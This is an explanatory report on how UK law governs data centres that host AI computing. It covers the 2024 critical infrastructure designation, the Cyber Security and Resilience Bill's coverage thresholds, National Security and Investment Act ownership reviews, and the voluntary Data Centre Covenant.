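# UK data centres as critical national infrastructure: the state's powers of inspection, direction and ownership review over AI computing

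## How AI computing is hosted in Britain and who can regulate it

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of computers, with the power, cooling and physical security needed to run them. Banks, hospitals and government departments depend on data centres, as do AI companies, which train and run their models on specialised chips there. In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), its label for facilities, systems and services whose loss would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security.

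The British state's power over these sites comes mostly from two bodies of law. Cyber security regulation is being rewritten by Parliament through the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill). The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act) lets ministers review changes of ownership and control. Ownership inside a data centre is usually split between companies, and how far either body of law reaches towards an AI model depends on which company owns what.

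### The layers of a hosted AI cluster

An AI cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one task. Hosted AI compute means AI chips running in a UK data centre, whoever owns the building, the chips or the models. There are usually five layers between the ground and the model.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The site, the structure and its grid connection | A property investor, an infrastructure fund or the operator |
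| Operator | The company that runs the building, with its power, cooling and physical security | A specialist data centre company, or a cloud provider that builds for itself |
| Cloud provider or other tenant | A company that places or rents computing equipment in the building, often to sell computing time to others | A large cloud company, often American, or a smaller firm that specialises in AI chips |
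| Chips | The AI processors, with their servers and cabling | The tenant, a leasing company that finances it, or the AI developer |
| Model developer and weights | The company that trained the model, and the numbers the model learned in training | The AI developer, often a foreign company |

Suppose an American developer wants to serve British customers from a site near London. It rents chips from a cloud provider, which leases two halls from a data centre operator. A pension fund owns the land. To run its model, the developer sends a copy of the weights over the network to the provider's storage, and the servers load them into the chips' memory, where they stay while the model answers requests. No goods pass through customs. The developer can delete the copy about as easily as it made it, and anyone who steals the copy can run the model elsewhere.

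The companies in this chain also know different things about the computing. An operator can measure how much power each hall draws and check who enters, but it normally cannot see what its tenants' machines are computing. The cloud provider knows which customer rents which chips. Usually only the developer knows exactly which model is running and what it can do. A regulator with power over the building may therefore be dealing with the company that knows least about the AI.

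*Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 23 November 2026), sorts data centres into four types. An enterprise data centre is owned and run by a single organisation for its own use. The operator of a colocation data centre rents space to customers. Hyperscale data centres are very large facilities built by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. AI data centres specialise in the high-performance computing needed for AI development.

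These types overlap, because "AI" describes the equipment while "enterprise" and "colocation" describe who owns and uses the site. AI chips can sit in a colocation building or on a hyperscale campus, and the legal position differs between the two. On a hyperscale campus, one corporate group may own and run the building, own the chips and, in Google's case, have trained the model as well. In a colocation building, several companies linked by contracts split these roles, and a legal duty on one does not automatically bind the others.

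Britain has about 2 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity, according to Clark and colleagues, and the government estimates that the country will need about 6 GW by 2030. Both figures measure the maximum power that sites can draw and include ordinary computing as well as AI, so they can't be used to work out how many AI chips are in the country. The government has also named five AI Growth Zones, places able to support data centres of more than 500 megawatts. One site of that size would equal a quarter of Britain's current capacity. The Bill determines which sites to regulate by their rated IT load, a narrower measure that covers only the power a data centre can supply to its computing equipment.

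Ministers have some influence over whether a data centre is built. Developers can opt to have the Secretary of State decide their planning application rather than the local council. Since October 2026, a voluntary Data Centre Covenant has also offered quicker grid connections to "strategic" projects that meet its tests. This influence is strongest before any chips arrive. Once a cluster is running, the state has to rely on cyber security and investment law.

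### The three legal instruments

An Act is a law that both Houses of Parliament have passed and the King has approved, a step called Royal Assent. Acts often leave detail to ministers, who supply it in regulations, also known as secondary legislation. Parliament can reject regulations but can almost never amend them. A code of practice ranks below regulations and sets out how a company can meet its legal duties. A company does not normally break the law just by departing from the code, but a regulator may count this against it.

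Peers have argued over how firmly the Bill keeps these levels apart. Clause 37 would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny required for a code of practice, even though the Act itself would set those requirements. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* lists an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones to delete this power. It was a probing amendment, which peers table to make a minister explain a provision.

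The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which are now in force, require companies that provide certain essential services to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. A minister said in a parliamentary debate on the Bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, that they cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers. Those digital services include cloud computing, so a cloud provider that rents out AI chips can already have duties under the Regulations, while the company that runs the building that houses the chips generally has none. The Regulations implemented an EU directive, and ministers lost the power they had used to update them when Britain left the EU, so a Bill is needed to change them.

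The UK cyber Bill would extend the NIS Regulations to more companies, but it binds nobody until it becomes an Act. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported when the Bill went to the Lords that these companies include data centres. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Bill would also cover managed service providers, which run IT systems for other businesses, and critical suppliers, which a regulator could designate because an essential or digital service depends on them. It would raise penalties, shorten the deadlines for reporting incidents and let a minister give binding orders on national security grounds.

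The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* explains that the NSI Act came into force on 4 January 2022 and that buyers of certain companies in 17 sensitive areas of the economy may need approval before they complete a purchase. AI and data infrastructure are among the 17. If buyers complete without the required approval, the purchase is void and they may face civil or criminal penalties. Ministers can call in an acquisition for a full national security assessment, and can then make a final order that blocks it, unwinds it or attaches conditions.

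Cyber security duties would apply to an operator for as long as it ran a regulated site. Investment powers depend on an acquisition, so ministers cannot use them to review a company whose ownership and assets have not changed hands. Britain has no general AI statute to cover cases that fall outside both regimes. DLA Piper noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, did not mention a dedicated AI Bill.

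### The regulators and the departments behind them

Twelve regulators enforce the NIS Regulations, each in its own sector. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the important one for data centres. Baroness Kidron's amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives an idea of its expected role. The amendment would let Ofcom bring a data centre of any size under regulation if it judged that an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The Bill's own test starts from size. The Information Commissioner, who also regulates data protection, oversees cloud companies and other digital service providers. Ofcom could therefore regulate the building that houses an AI cluster, while the Commissioner regulates the cloud service running inside it.

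The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice and helps organisations under attack, but it is not a regulator. Under the Bill it would receive incident notifications alongside the regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator either, although it probably knows more than any of the regulators about what those models can do. The Investment Security Unit, a team of civil servants, handles investment reviews by examining acquisitions and advising the minister who decides.

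Several peers think there are too many regulators. Pinsent Masons' *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’* quotes Lord Birt, a former head of the BBC, who called it "preposterous" to expect 12 sector regulators to keep up with cyber threats and proposed one expert office in their place. Stuart Davey, a lawyer at the firm, replied that a single regulator could be overwhelmed by notifications, and that the existing ones have spent the eight years since 2018 learning their sectors. Davey's point is a good one for energy or water but weaker for data centres, which would be new to the regime, though Ofcom already knows the related field of digital infrastructure.

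The government departments behind the regulators changed in July 2026. Until then, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for the Bill and the AI Security Institute, while the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, handled investment reviews. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and broke up DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, the AI Security Institute and AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office. The Investment Security Unit moves from there to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

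It is less clear which minister is responsible for the Bill, but it is very probably Lisa Nandy. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet assigned telecoms, media and online safety to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) but did not mention cyber security. Pinsent Masons reported that cyber security moved there too. The Privy Council's (2026) record supports this, as Nandy took office on 21 July as Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, with "Science, Innovation and Technology" in brackets in her title.

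Weeks later, in August, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs a select committee, had complained that ministers would still not confirm where DSIT's teams were going. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* pointed out that it was also unclear that summer which department would sponsor the Information Commissioner's office.

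The unit that reviews investments started in the old business department and moved to the Cabinet Office in February 2023. The 2026 change returns it roughly to where it began, according to the law firm BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026). But four months after the announced move, the notice of a final order dated 23 November 2026, *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology Co., Limited* (2026), still came out under the Cabinet Office's name and attributed the order only to "the Secretary of State". Perhaps the transfer was unfinished, or the unit was still using its old web page.

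This split has limited legal effect, because statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State", and any minister who holds that rank can use them. According to a note on the published text of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, more than one minister has been able to exercise its functions since May 2023. The split could still be awkward in practice, because an official worried about one AI cluster would look to DCMS for the cyber rules and to DBIST for the ownership review, while the people who test models work for the Cabinet Office.

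### Where the Bill stands

The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs debated the Bill's general principles at second reading on 6 January 2026 and finished line-by-line scrutiny in committee on 24 February. A Bill normally lapses when a parliamentary session ends, but Parliament carried this one over into the session that opened on 13 May.

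The Commons completed the bill's remaining stages on 16 June. That day MPs voted 255 to 77 against a new clause that bears directly on foreign-owned computing. The clause, as described in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have required the government to publish a Digital Sovereignty Strategy on the risks of foreign interference and of reliance on foreign technology.

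The Lords received the Bill on 17 June, debated its principles on 14 July and began detailed scrutiny on 1 September. James Morris, who heads the cyber think tank CSBR, had warned that the break-up of DSIT could stall the Bill, but the Lords had sent it back with amendments by late November. On 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee found that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs and urged ministers to widen its scope (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

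MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records one vote, in which MPs rejected a proposed change to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 to 93. Most of the 93 were Conservatives. According to Business Quarter, the Lords were due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on one text before Royal Assent, so the Bill was not yet law on 6 December 2026, though it was close.

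After Royal Assent, the Bill would take effect slowly, with a planned implementation period that runs into 2029, according to Pinsent Masons. The government had meant to launch consultations on key elements over the summer of 2026, but these were in doubt after the reorganisation. Some of the Bill's powers will have no effect until ministers make regulations under them. According to DLA Piper, these include the powers to bring further services into the regime and to update security requirements. The government's amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, tabled on 19 October, also depends on later secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

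The NSI Act already applies in full, but its list of sensitive sectors is due to change. In March 2026 the government confirmed that it would narrow the definition of the AI sector and clarify that of data infrastructure. The narrower AI definition would exclude, for example, routine business use of licensed AI systems. These changes also need secondary legislation, as RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* noted in late September. Until ministers make that legislation, buyers of AI companies and data centres must use the existing definitions.

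## What the 2024 critical infrastructure designation changed

The government designated data centres as CNI on 12 September 2024, 14 months before it introduced the Bill. The designation brought the industry into closer contact with government but gave officials no new legal powers over data centres. In October 2026 ministers turned to the Data Centre Covenant, which also needs no legislation. Under it, they offer quicker grid connections to companies that meet a set of tests, including one on security.

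### The announcement of September 2024

Ministers explained the designation in a written statement to both Houses, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024). Data centres hold valuable data that attracts cyber and physical attacks, and other essential services depend on them. Floods and heatwaves can also disable them, and ministers expected AI to increase demand for them. Ministers acknowledged that the sector already had high standards, but the government wanted better "visibility and engagement". DSIT, then the technology department, would work to understand how operators were already managing these risks.

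DSIT's press release the same day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* (2024), promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor threats to data centres, give operators priority access to security agencies such as the NCSC, and coordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. If attackers hit a data centre holding critical NHS data, the government would "intervene" to ensure contingency plans protected appointments and operations. DSIT cited no power to compel anyone in such a case, so intervening would presumably mean helping or persuading the operator and the NHS.

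Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of summer 2024, which disrupted 60% of GP practices. This was an odd example, because the failure came from a faulty security software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and better-protected data centres would not have prevented it.

According to notes to the press release, the status covers cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google as well as data centre buildings. A cloud provider that rents out AI chips therefore seems to fall within it, along with the operator of the building. Neither document mentions the companies that develop AI models. A developer that only rents chips would benefit indirectly, because the government would help to protect the site and the cloud service it uses.

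DSIT presented the change as the first new CNI designation since Space and Defence in 2015, and said it put data centres on a par with water and energy. But the ministerial statement made data infrastructure a sub-sector of Communications rather than a sector of its own. It came under existing structures led by the Cabinet Office, with DSIT responsible for its security and resilience.

### The consultations that led to it

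Officials had been considering the security of data centres for more than two years by then. In May 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was then in charge of data policy, asked for views on the security and resilience of data centres and cloud services. DSIT, its successor in that role, proposed a new statutory framework for data centres in a December 2023 consultation, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*. The consultation defined data infrastructure broadly, as the physical and virtual assets and services that store, process or transmit data, but its proposals concentrated on companies that rent data centre space to others.

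Equinix, a large colocation company, said on the day of the designation that it had played an important role in the consultation process behind it. But the December 2023 proposal was for regulation, which needed an Act. The government changed at the July 2024 election before any Bill had appeared, and the new ministers said that summer that they would introduce a cyber security Bill. They could designate data centres straight away without Parliament's approval, so the industry received the status and the offer of help well before the duties.

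### The legal effect of CNI status

No Act sets out how infrastructure becomes CNI. Ministers decide which sectors count, the responsible department works out which parts of its sector are critical, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the system. *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*, by Martin Cook of the law firm Burges Salmon, limits the term to the critical elements of infrastructure, which suggests that not every server room qualifies. But the September 2024 announcement set no minimum size and listed no sites, so an operator could not tell from it whether a particular building counted as critical.

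Under the NIS Regulations, a regulator that designates a company as an operator of an essential service must notify it in writing. The company then has legal duties and can appeal to a tribunal. CNI status brings no such notice or appeal because it does not change the company's legal position.

Ministers can label a sector, set up a team and offer advice without an Act, but they need legal authority to enter private property or give binding orders. English courts have applied this rule since *Entick v Carrington* in 1765, when the King's messengers lost a case over their search of a writer's house. CNI status alone therefore gives officials no right to enter a data centre. The operator could also refuse to say which tenants had AI chips in the building, and its contracts might require it to refuse.

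Ministers' powers to direct water and electricity companies come from legislation, not from CNI status. The Water Industry Act 1991 lets them give water companies directions on national security grounds, and the Electricity Act 1989 lets them direct electricity companies to keep supplies secure. In September 2024 no equivalent Act existed for data centre operators. Being placed in the Communications sub-sector also did not make these operators telecoms providers, which have security duties under the Communications Act 2003.

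Most lawyers who commented on the announcement thought it did not immediately change the law. CMS's *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”* found no immediate change in legislation. Paul Williams, a merger specialist at Pinsent Masons, said the status added no immediate requirement for data centre deals to go through national security screening, though changes might follow.

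Burness Paull's *UK data centres classed as critical national infrastructure* took the opposite view, expecting designation to "undoubtedly increase" existing standards, with stricter security measures, faster incident reporting and larger fines. That was a fair forecast of where policy was heading, but designation could not produce those results by itself. The NIS Regulations define which companies they bind, and CNI status does not bring a company within them. Designation therefore did not allow a regulator to fine an operator for missing a standard that no law had imposed on it.

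The government's answers support the narrower reading. In October 2025, 13 months after the designation, an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI's UK data storage facilities would be subject to routine government security audits. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected to introduce "proportionate regulatory oversight" of data centres through the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025). If CNI status had already given officials a right to audit, the minister could have cited it. In January 2026 Narayan gave a similar answer about protections and ownership safeguards for large AI sites, citing the designation and the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026).

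### Other laws that protect important sites

Some Acts attach legal consequences to important sites, but they use their own definitions. The National Security Act 2023 creates a category of "prohibited places", which covers certain defence sites and buildings that the intelligence agencies own or control and use for their work. Anyone who enters or inspects one for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests can face up to 14 years in prison. Unauthorised entry is a lesser offence, and the police can order people to leave.

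CNI designation does not make a commercial data centre a prohibited place. Ministers would have to add it by regulations, and could do so only if they reasonably considered this necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK. They must take into account the information a site holds or processes and the technology on it, and a building full of advanced AI chips and model weights could well meet the necessity test. A data centre that GCHQ owned and used would already be a prohibited place.

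Even then, the powers would be aimed at intruders. They would help the police deal with someone photographing a site for a foreign state, but would not entitle a minister to inspect the servers or tell the operator to disconnect a tenant. Stealing model weights over the internet would mainly fall under other offences, such as those on computer misuse.

The Public Order Act 2023 makes it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure", which it defines by a separate list. The list Parliament passed includes roads, railways, airports and newspaper printing presses, but not data centres. Ministers can extend it by regulations. Data centres' CNI status may give them a reason to do so, but does not automatically add data centres to the list.

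### How much the designation matters in practice

The best argument for the designation is that it prepares operators and officials for an emergency. When a major site fails, someone has to decide quickly which hospital systems to restore first and who should speak to the fire service. An operator that already knows the officials will lose less time, and the NCSC can give better help if it already understands the site. This needs no legal powers if the operator wants the help, as most victims of an attack would. But DSIT, which was to run this work, no longer exists, and the contacts are useful only if they survived its break-up.

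The designation has also influenced political arguments. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons argued in 2024 that if data centres were critical infrastructure, it made sense for ministers to be able to decide the planning applications for some of them. The government later gave developers the option of a ministerial decision. In July 2026 the Scottish National Party's council passed a motion for a moratorium on data centres in Scotland. Adshead (2026) reported in *SNP council backs datacentre halt and creates Burnham dilemma* that the CNI designation strained Andy Burnham's support for devolving power to the regions. The designation did not override Scottish planning law, but supporters of new data centres could cite it.

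Sceptics can point out that little of the offer was new or specific. Mishcon de Reya's *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* noted that the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, already published guidance for data centre owners and their customers. That guidance, *Data Centre Security*, leaves perimeter and building security to the operator and warns that some foreign governments, including those of China and Russia, may require access to data. Mishcon de Reya added that the government had not said how much support the large cloud providers would get. The announcement also gave no budget for the new team.

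DSIT also claimed that CNI status would deter cyber criminals. The Record asked how and got no response. The status carries no extra penalty for attackers, so it's hard to see why it would deter a criminal gang, and a hostile state might see it as a reason to attack.

Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace warned in The Stack's *Data centres classified as critical national infrastructure* that new restrictions could affect every user of a building, including those that have nothing to do with critical services, because many data centres serve several customers. Designation alone avoids this problem because it imposes no restrictions, but binding rules would have to deal with it, particularly in a colocation building where one hall holds a foreign developer's AI chips and the next holds a bank's servers.

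On balance, the sceptics are right about the law, but the supporters have a reasonable case about emergencies. With hosted AI compute, if thieves are trying to steal model weights, the developer, the cloud provider and the government all want to stop them, so advice and quick contact with the NCSC could help. If ministers are instead worried about the developer itself or its foreign owner, the status helps them very little because the company can decline to cooperate.

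### The Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published alongside the Budget on 28 October 2026, tries to make cooperation more attractive. It argues that Britain can't rely entirely on overseas infrastructure as AI becomes part of the NHS and defence, and that domestic capacity would give the country more options if computing became scarce worldwide. It encourages all data centres to meet five tests, which "strategic" ones must meet to qualify for extra government help.

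The first four tests cover energy costs, local communities, the environment, and jobs and suppliers. Under these tests, new facilities should have a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning that cooling and other overheads use no more than 30 megawatts for every 100 used by the computers. Strategic sites should also report their energy and water use every year.

The fifth test, on security, has four parts, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). Data centres should:

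- give the NHS and other public services secure and reliable access to computing;
- work with national technical authorities, including the NCSC;
- share relevant information with the government;
- take part in government exercises on how to prioritise essential services.

These commitments are much vaguer than the energy target. "Relevant information" could mean a warning about an attack, or a list of tenants and the number of AI chips each one has. An operator could reasonably share the warning but refuse to share the list. The exercises would rehearse decisions about which services to keep running when capacity is short, but they would not entitle ministers to take capacity from a paying customer in a real shortage.

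Some companies could also keep the promise of computing for public services more easily than others. A cloud provider that owns its chips can reserve some for the NHS, but a colocation operator has no chips of its own, so it could keep the promise only by finding a tenant willing to supply the computing.

Ministers appear to decide who qualifies. Bot Mutiny reports plans for a Ministerial Control Centre led by the Minister for AI, with help from a Treasury minister and energy ministers. The list includes no security minister. The government has yet to define a "strategic" data centre and says it will publish further criteria, so developers cannot yet know whether their sites would qualify.

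In return, developers would get help with electricity, which many badly need. The government would use powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act to reserve grid connections and reallocate capacity that other projects give up. It would work with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system, and with the network companies to find places with capacity before 2030. It would also help strategic sites take over connection contracts from other data centres. If none of this secured power in time, "exceptionally strategic" projects could generate their own on site until a connection was ready.

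Whether that is enough to change a company's behaviour depends on the project. *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from a large AI data centre planned in Essex with the British company Nscale after delays in securing power. A developer in that position might agree to a lot in return for an early connection. But Koopman also cited Science Works research which found that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenants. A faster connection is worth less to a developer with no customers, and little to an existing data centre that already has all the power it needs.

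A company that ignores the Covenant breaks no law. It keeps the same legal duties and goes through the ordinary grid connection queue and planning process. It is less clear what happens to a company that accepts the help and then breaks its promises. Bot Mutiny found no penalty or enforcement mechanism in the text. Ministers could refuse further support, and they might be able to write some promises into binding contracts or planning agreements, but the Covenant does not commit them to doing so.

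Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander (2026) that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Jones was talking about energy and the climate, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to security, where the commitments are harder to measure. A developer may also make these commitments years before it knows who will rent the halls. If a foreign AI company later moves in, its landlord's promises bind it only if the landlord has put them in the lease.

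## Which data centres and AI companies the Bill covers

The CNI designation and the Covenant rely on voluntary cooperation, whereas the Bill would impose legal duties, but only on companies that fit one of its categories. These include companies that run large enough data centres and cloud providers that rent out computing. The Bill has no category for companies that develop AI models, so it would cover a developer only if the developer's other activities fit a category.

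The Bill as introduced in November 2025 set a threshold of 1 megawatt (MW) for data centres that serve other organisations and 10 MW for those that serve only their owner. The government's factsheet on data centres gave the same figures in March 2026, and a peer still used them as the starting point for an amendment tabled in August. The Bill originally made Ofcom and the Secretary of State joint regulators of data centres, but government amendments in the Commons made Ofcom the sole regulator. After Royal Assent, ministers would still have to make regulations to bring the data centre rules into force.

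### What counts as a data centre

The Bill defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with space to house, connect and run IT equipment, along with supporting infrastructure. That infrastructure must include at least one of an electricity supply, environmental controls such as cooling, or systems that keep the site secure and resilient. The regulated service is therefore the building and its systems, so a tenant that installs AI servers in someone else's building does not provide a data centre service, regardless of how many it installs.

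This also limits what the operator must protect. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, companies have to manage risks to the systems they rely on to provide their regulated service. For an operator, those would include the computers that control the cooling and the doors, but probably not a tenant's AI servers.

A "structure" can be a building, part of a building or a group of buildings. Several small buildings on one campus might therefore count as a single data centre and together reach the threshold. A company that leases an empty floor and installs its own power and cooling might be the operator of that floor, even though someone else owns the building. The definition has no rule for where one data centre ends and the next begins, which could matter a lot to a company near the threshold.

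The Bill does not require a data centre to be purpose-built, so a converted warehouse full of AI chips would count if it was large enough. Most server rooms are excluded, mainly because they use too little power. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* interprets the definition more narrowly, as excluding both smaller server rooms and facilities that were not purpose-built.

### How many AI racks reach the thresholds

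Rated IT load excludes cooling and other overheads, so a site that draws 13 MW in total has 10 MW for its computers at the Covenant's target efficiency of 1.3.

The Bill's threshold is based on the maximum power available to IT equipment, while the factsheet refers to the power supply to installed equipment during normal operation. A new data centre that can supply 5 MW to computers, but whose tenants have so far installed servers that use only 0.5 MW, would meet the 1 MW threshold under the Bill's wording but arguably not under the factsheet's. The Bill's wording would prevail in law. It is also easier to apply, because an operator can tell from the electrical design whether it meets the threshold, without measuring how much power its tenants use.

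A data centre needs few racks of AI equipment to reach these thresholds. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips announced in 2024, draws about 120 kilowatts (kW). Nine of these racks would take a site past the lower threshold of one megawatt (1,000 kW). Reaching the higher threshold would take 84 racks, or about 6,000 chips. Nvidia has announced plans for racks that draw 600 kW.

| Power per rack | Racks needed to reach 1 MW | Racks needed to reach 10 MW |
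|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (ordinary servers) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 120 kW (GB200 NVL72) | 9 | 84 |
| 600 kW (planned by Nvidia) | 2 | 17 |

Real clusters would need slightly fewer AI racks than this, because storage and network equipment also use some of the available power.

The thresholds apply to the data centre as a whole, not to each tenant, so a developer with a single rack in a 20 MW colocation building is using a regulated site. A 500 MW site in an AI Growth Zone would far exceed either threshold. Which threshold applies therefore matters only for fairly small sites, such as a start-up's own cluster.

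### When a developer runs its own data centre

The 10 MW threshold applies to data centres run "on an enterprise basis", meaning that a company owns or manages the site in connection with its own business and the site's sole purpose is to provide IT services for that business.

If an AI developer's researchers use its 5 MW data centre only to train models, the site is an enterprise data centre and falls below the threshold for that category. If the developer rents a spare hall to another company, the site no longer serves only the developer, so the 1 MW threshold applies and the whole site is regulated.

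A site where the developer's models answer questions from paying customers over the internet is harder to classify, but the lower threshold seems to apply. The developer could argue that the computers serve its own business, just as a bank's data centre serves the bank even when customers use it to check their balances. But the bank uses computers to provide banking, whereas the developer's product is itself an IT service. The factsheet also supports the lower threshold, because it describes enterprise data centres as those that operate solely for their owner's IT needs. The data centre provisions do not define "information technology services", though, so Ofcom or a court might have to settle the point.

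How a developer organises its companies could also affect the result. The test refers to a person's own undertaking, and each company in a group is a separate legal person. If one subsidiary owns the building and another trains the models, the owner may be providing a service to somebody else. This does not affect a developer's largest clusters, which would exceed 10 MW anyway.

### Foreign operators and exemptions

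The Bill applies only to data centres in the UK, wherever their operators are based. An American company that runs a site near London would have the same duties as a British one. A British company's site in Norway would not be covered, even if it ran an AI model for British customers. Small businesses are not exempt, so a company with ten staff and a 2 MW site would be covered.

The Bill would also apply to the government's own data centres, with exceptions for national security. It would not cover services that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ provide themselves, or a commercial data centre service to the extent that it handles "secret" or "top secret" material for the government. If a company ran an AI model on secret defence data in one hall and sold ordinary computing from the next, only the work in the first hall would be exempt. Government contracts set separate security conditions for handling such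 material.

Public telecoms networks are also outside these rules, because telecoms law already covers their security. A telecoms company that rented out data centre space would still have duties for the data centre.

### Small sites and critical suppliers

Power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to how much harm a failure would do. The government's factsheet describes how two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave. The failures took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, and the trust had to spend £1.4 million on unplanned technology. The new data centre rules would probably not have covered these sites. The trust, Guy's and St Thomas' in London, ran them itself, so the 10 MW threshold would apply, and a hospital's computers rarely need close to that much power. The trust does already have duties under the NIS Regulations as a healthcare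 provider.

A data centre's size is an even worse guide to the risk of theft. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up only a terabyte or two, and a single GB200 rack has enough memory to hold several copies. A thief would get the same model from a small site as from a large one.

There is still a good practical case for a size test. An operator can tell whether it has to register without waiting for a regulator to judge its importance. A simple threshold would also catch most commercial hosting because the market is concentrated. According to the factsheet, ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity.

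Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the Bill through its Commons committee, accepted that capacity is an imperfect measure of how essential a data centre is, calling it "a proxy" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Narayan told MPs that the rules on critical suppliers would "in part" cover smaller sites that supply essential services.

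Before designating a supplier, a regulator would have to conclude that a cyber incident at the supplier could disrupt the service the regulator oversees, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life. In the committee debate on *Clause 12*, published by TheyWorkForYou, the minister said regulators would have to consult each other about designations. The clause leaves suppliers' security duties to regulations that ministers would make after a consultation. Until those regulations are made, a small data centre could be designated a critical supplier but have no security duties in that role.

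The rules also seem to cover only direct suppliers. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed including companies that supply an essential service through intermediaries (UK Parliament, *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*). If a hospital buys patient-record software from a company that keeps its servers in a small data centre, the health regulator could designate the software company but, without a change like this, probably not the data centre.

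Narayan was therefore right to say "in part". A small data centre whose only tenant is an AI developer may not supply any regulated service, in which case the critical supplier rules would not cover it, however valuable the developer's model weights were. If the tenant were a regulated cloud provider, the cloud regulator could consider designating the data centre's operator as a critical supplier.

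Regulation 8(3) of the NIS Regulations may answer the critics better. It lets a regulator designate a company below a threshold if an incident there would be likely to cause significant disruption to the essential service. Clause 5 of the Bill refers to this power in connection with data centres, so Ofcom could apparently use it. A company designated this way would be an operator of an essential service, with the same duties as a larger one. Baroness Kidron's amendment on data centres of any size would add a broader test that also takes account of the site's customers and its links to essential services. Both tests are better suited to outages than to thefts in which someone secretly copies a model without disrupting the service.

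### Companies that rent out or manage AI computing

The NIS Regulations already apply to cloud providers, and the Bill would define cloud computing more precisely. Under that definition, a service must give customers remote access to a pool of shareable computing resources that can grow or shrink automatically. Customers must be able to order what they need themselves, on demand. A system that a company runs only for its own business would not count.

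A website that rents out AI chips by the hour clearly fits this definition. A contract that reserves a whole cluster for one developer for five years fits less well, because the customer gets a fixed set of machines that nobody else can use. The provider might still be covered if the cluster were part of a larger pool. If it were not, and the provider rented space in someone else's building, neither the cloud rules nor the data centre rules would apply to the provider. This could be a serious gap, because AI developers often get their training capacity through such long contracts.

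Small cloud companies are exempt from the Bill's duties. The Bill uses an EU definition under which a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, usually counting linked companies. A new independent company could therefore own hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of AI chips and remain exempt while its sales were low. An amendment proposed by Baroness Kidron, in UK Parliament's list from 21 August, would let either the Information Commission, the body created to replace the Information Commissioner, or the AI Security Institute remove a company's exemption if it found that the service posed a risk out of proportion to the company's size.

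The Bill would also cover managed service providers for the first time. These companies look after a customer's IT systems under a contract and connect to those systems to do so. They would have the same regulator as cloud companies and the same exemption for small businesses. A company that ran an AI cluster for a developer, installing software and fixing faults, would probably count as a managed service provider. A data centre operator would not count as one simply for running the building.

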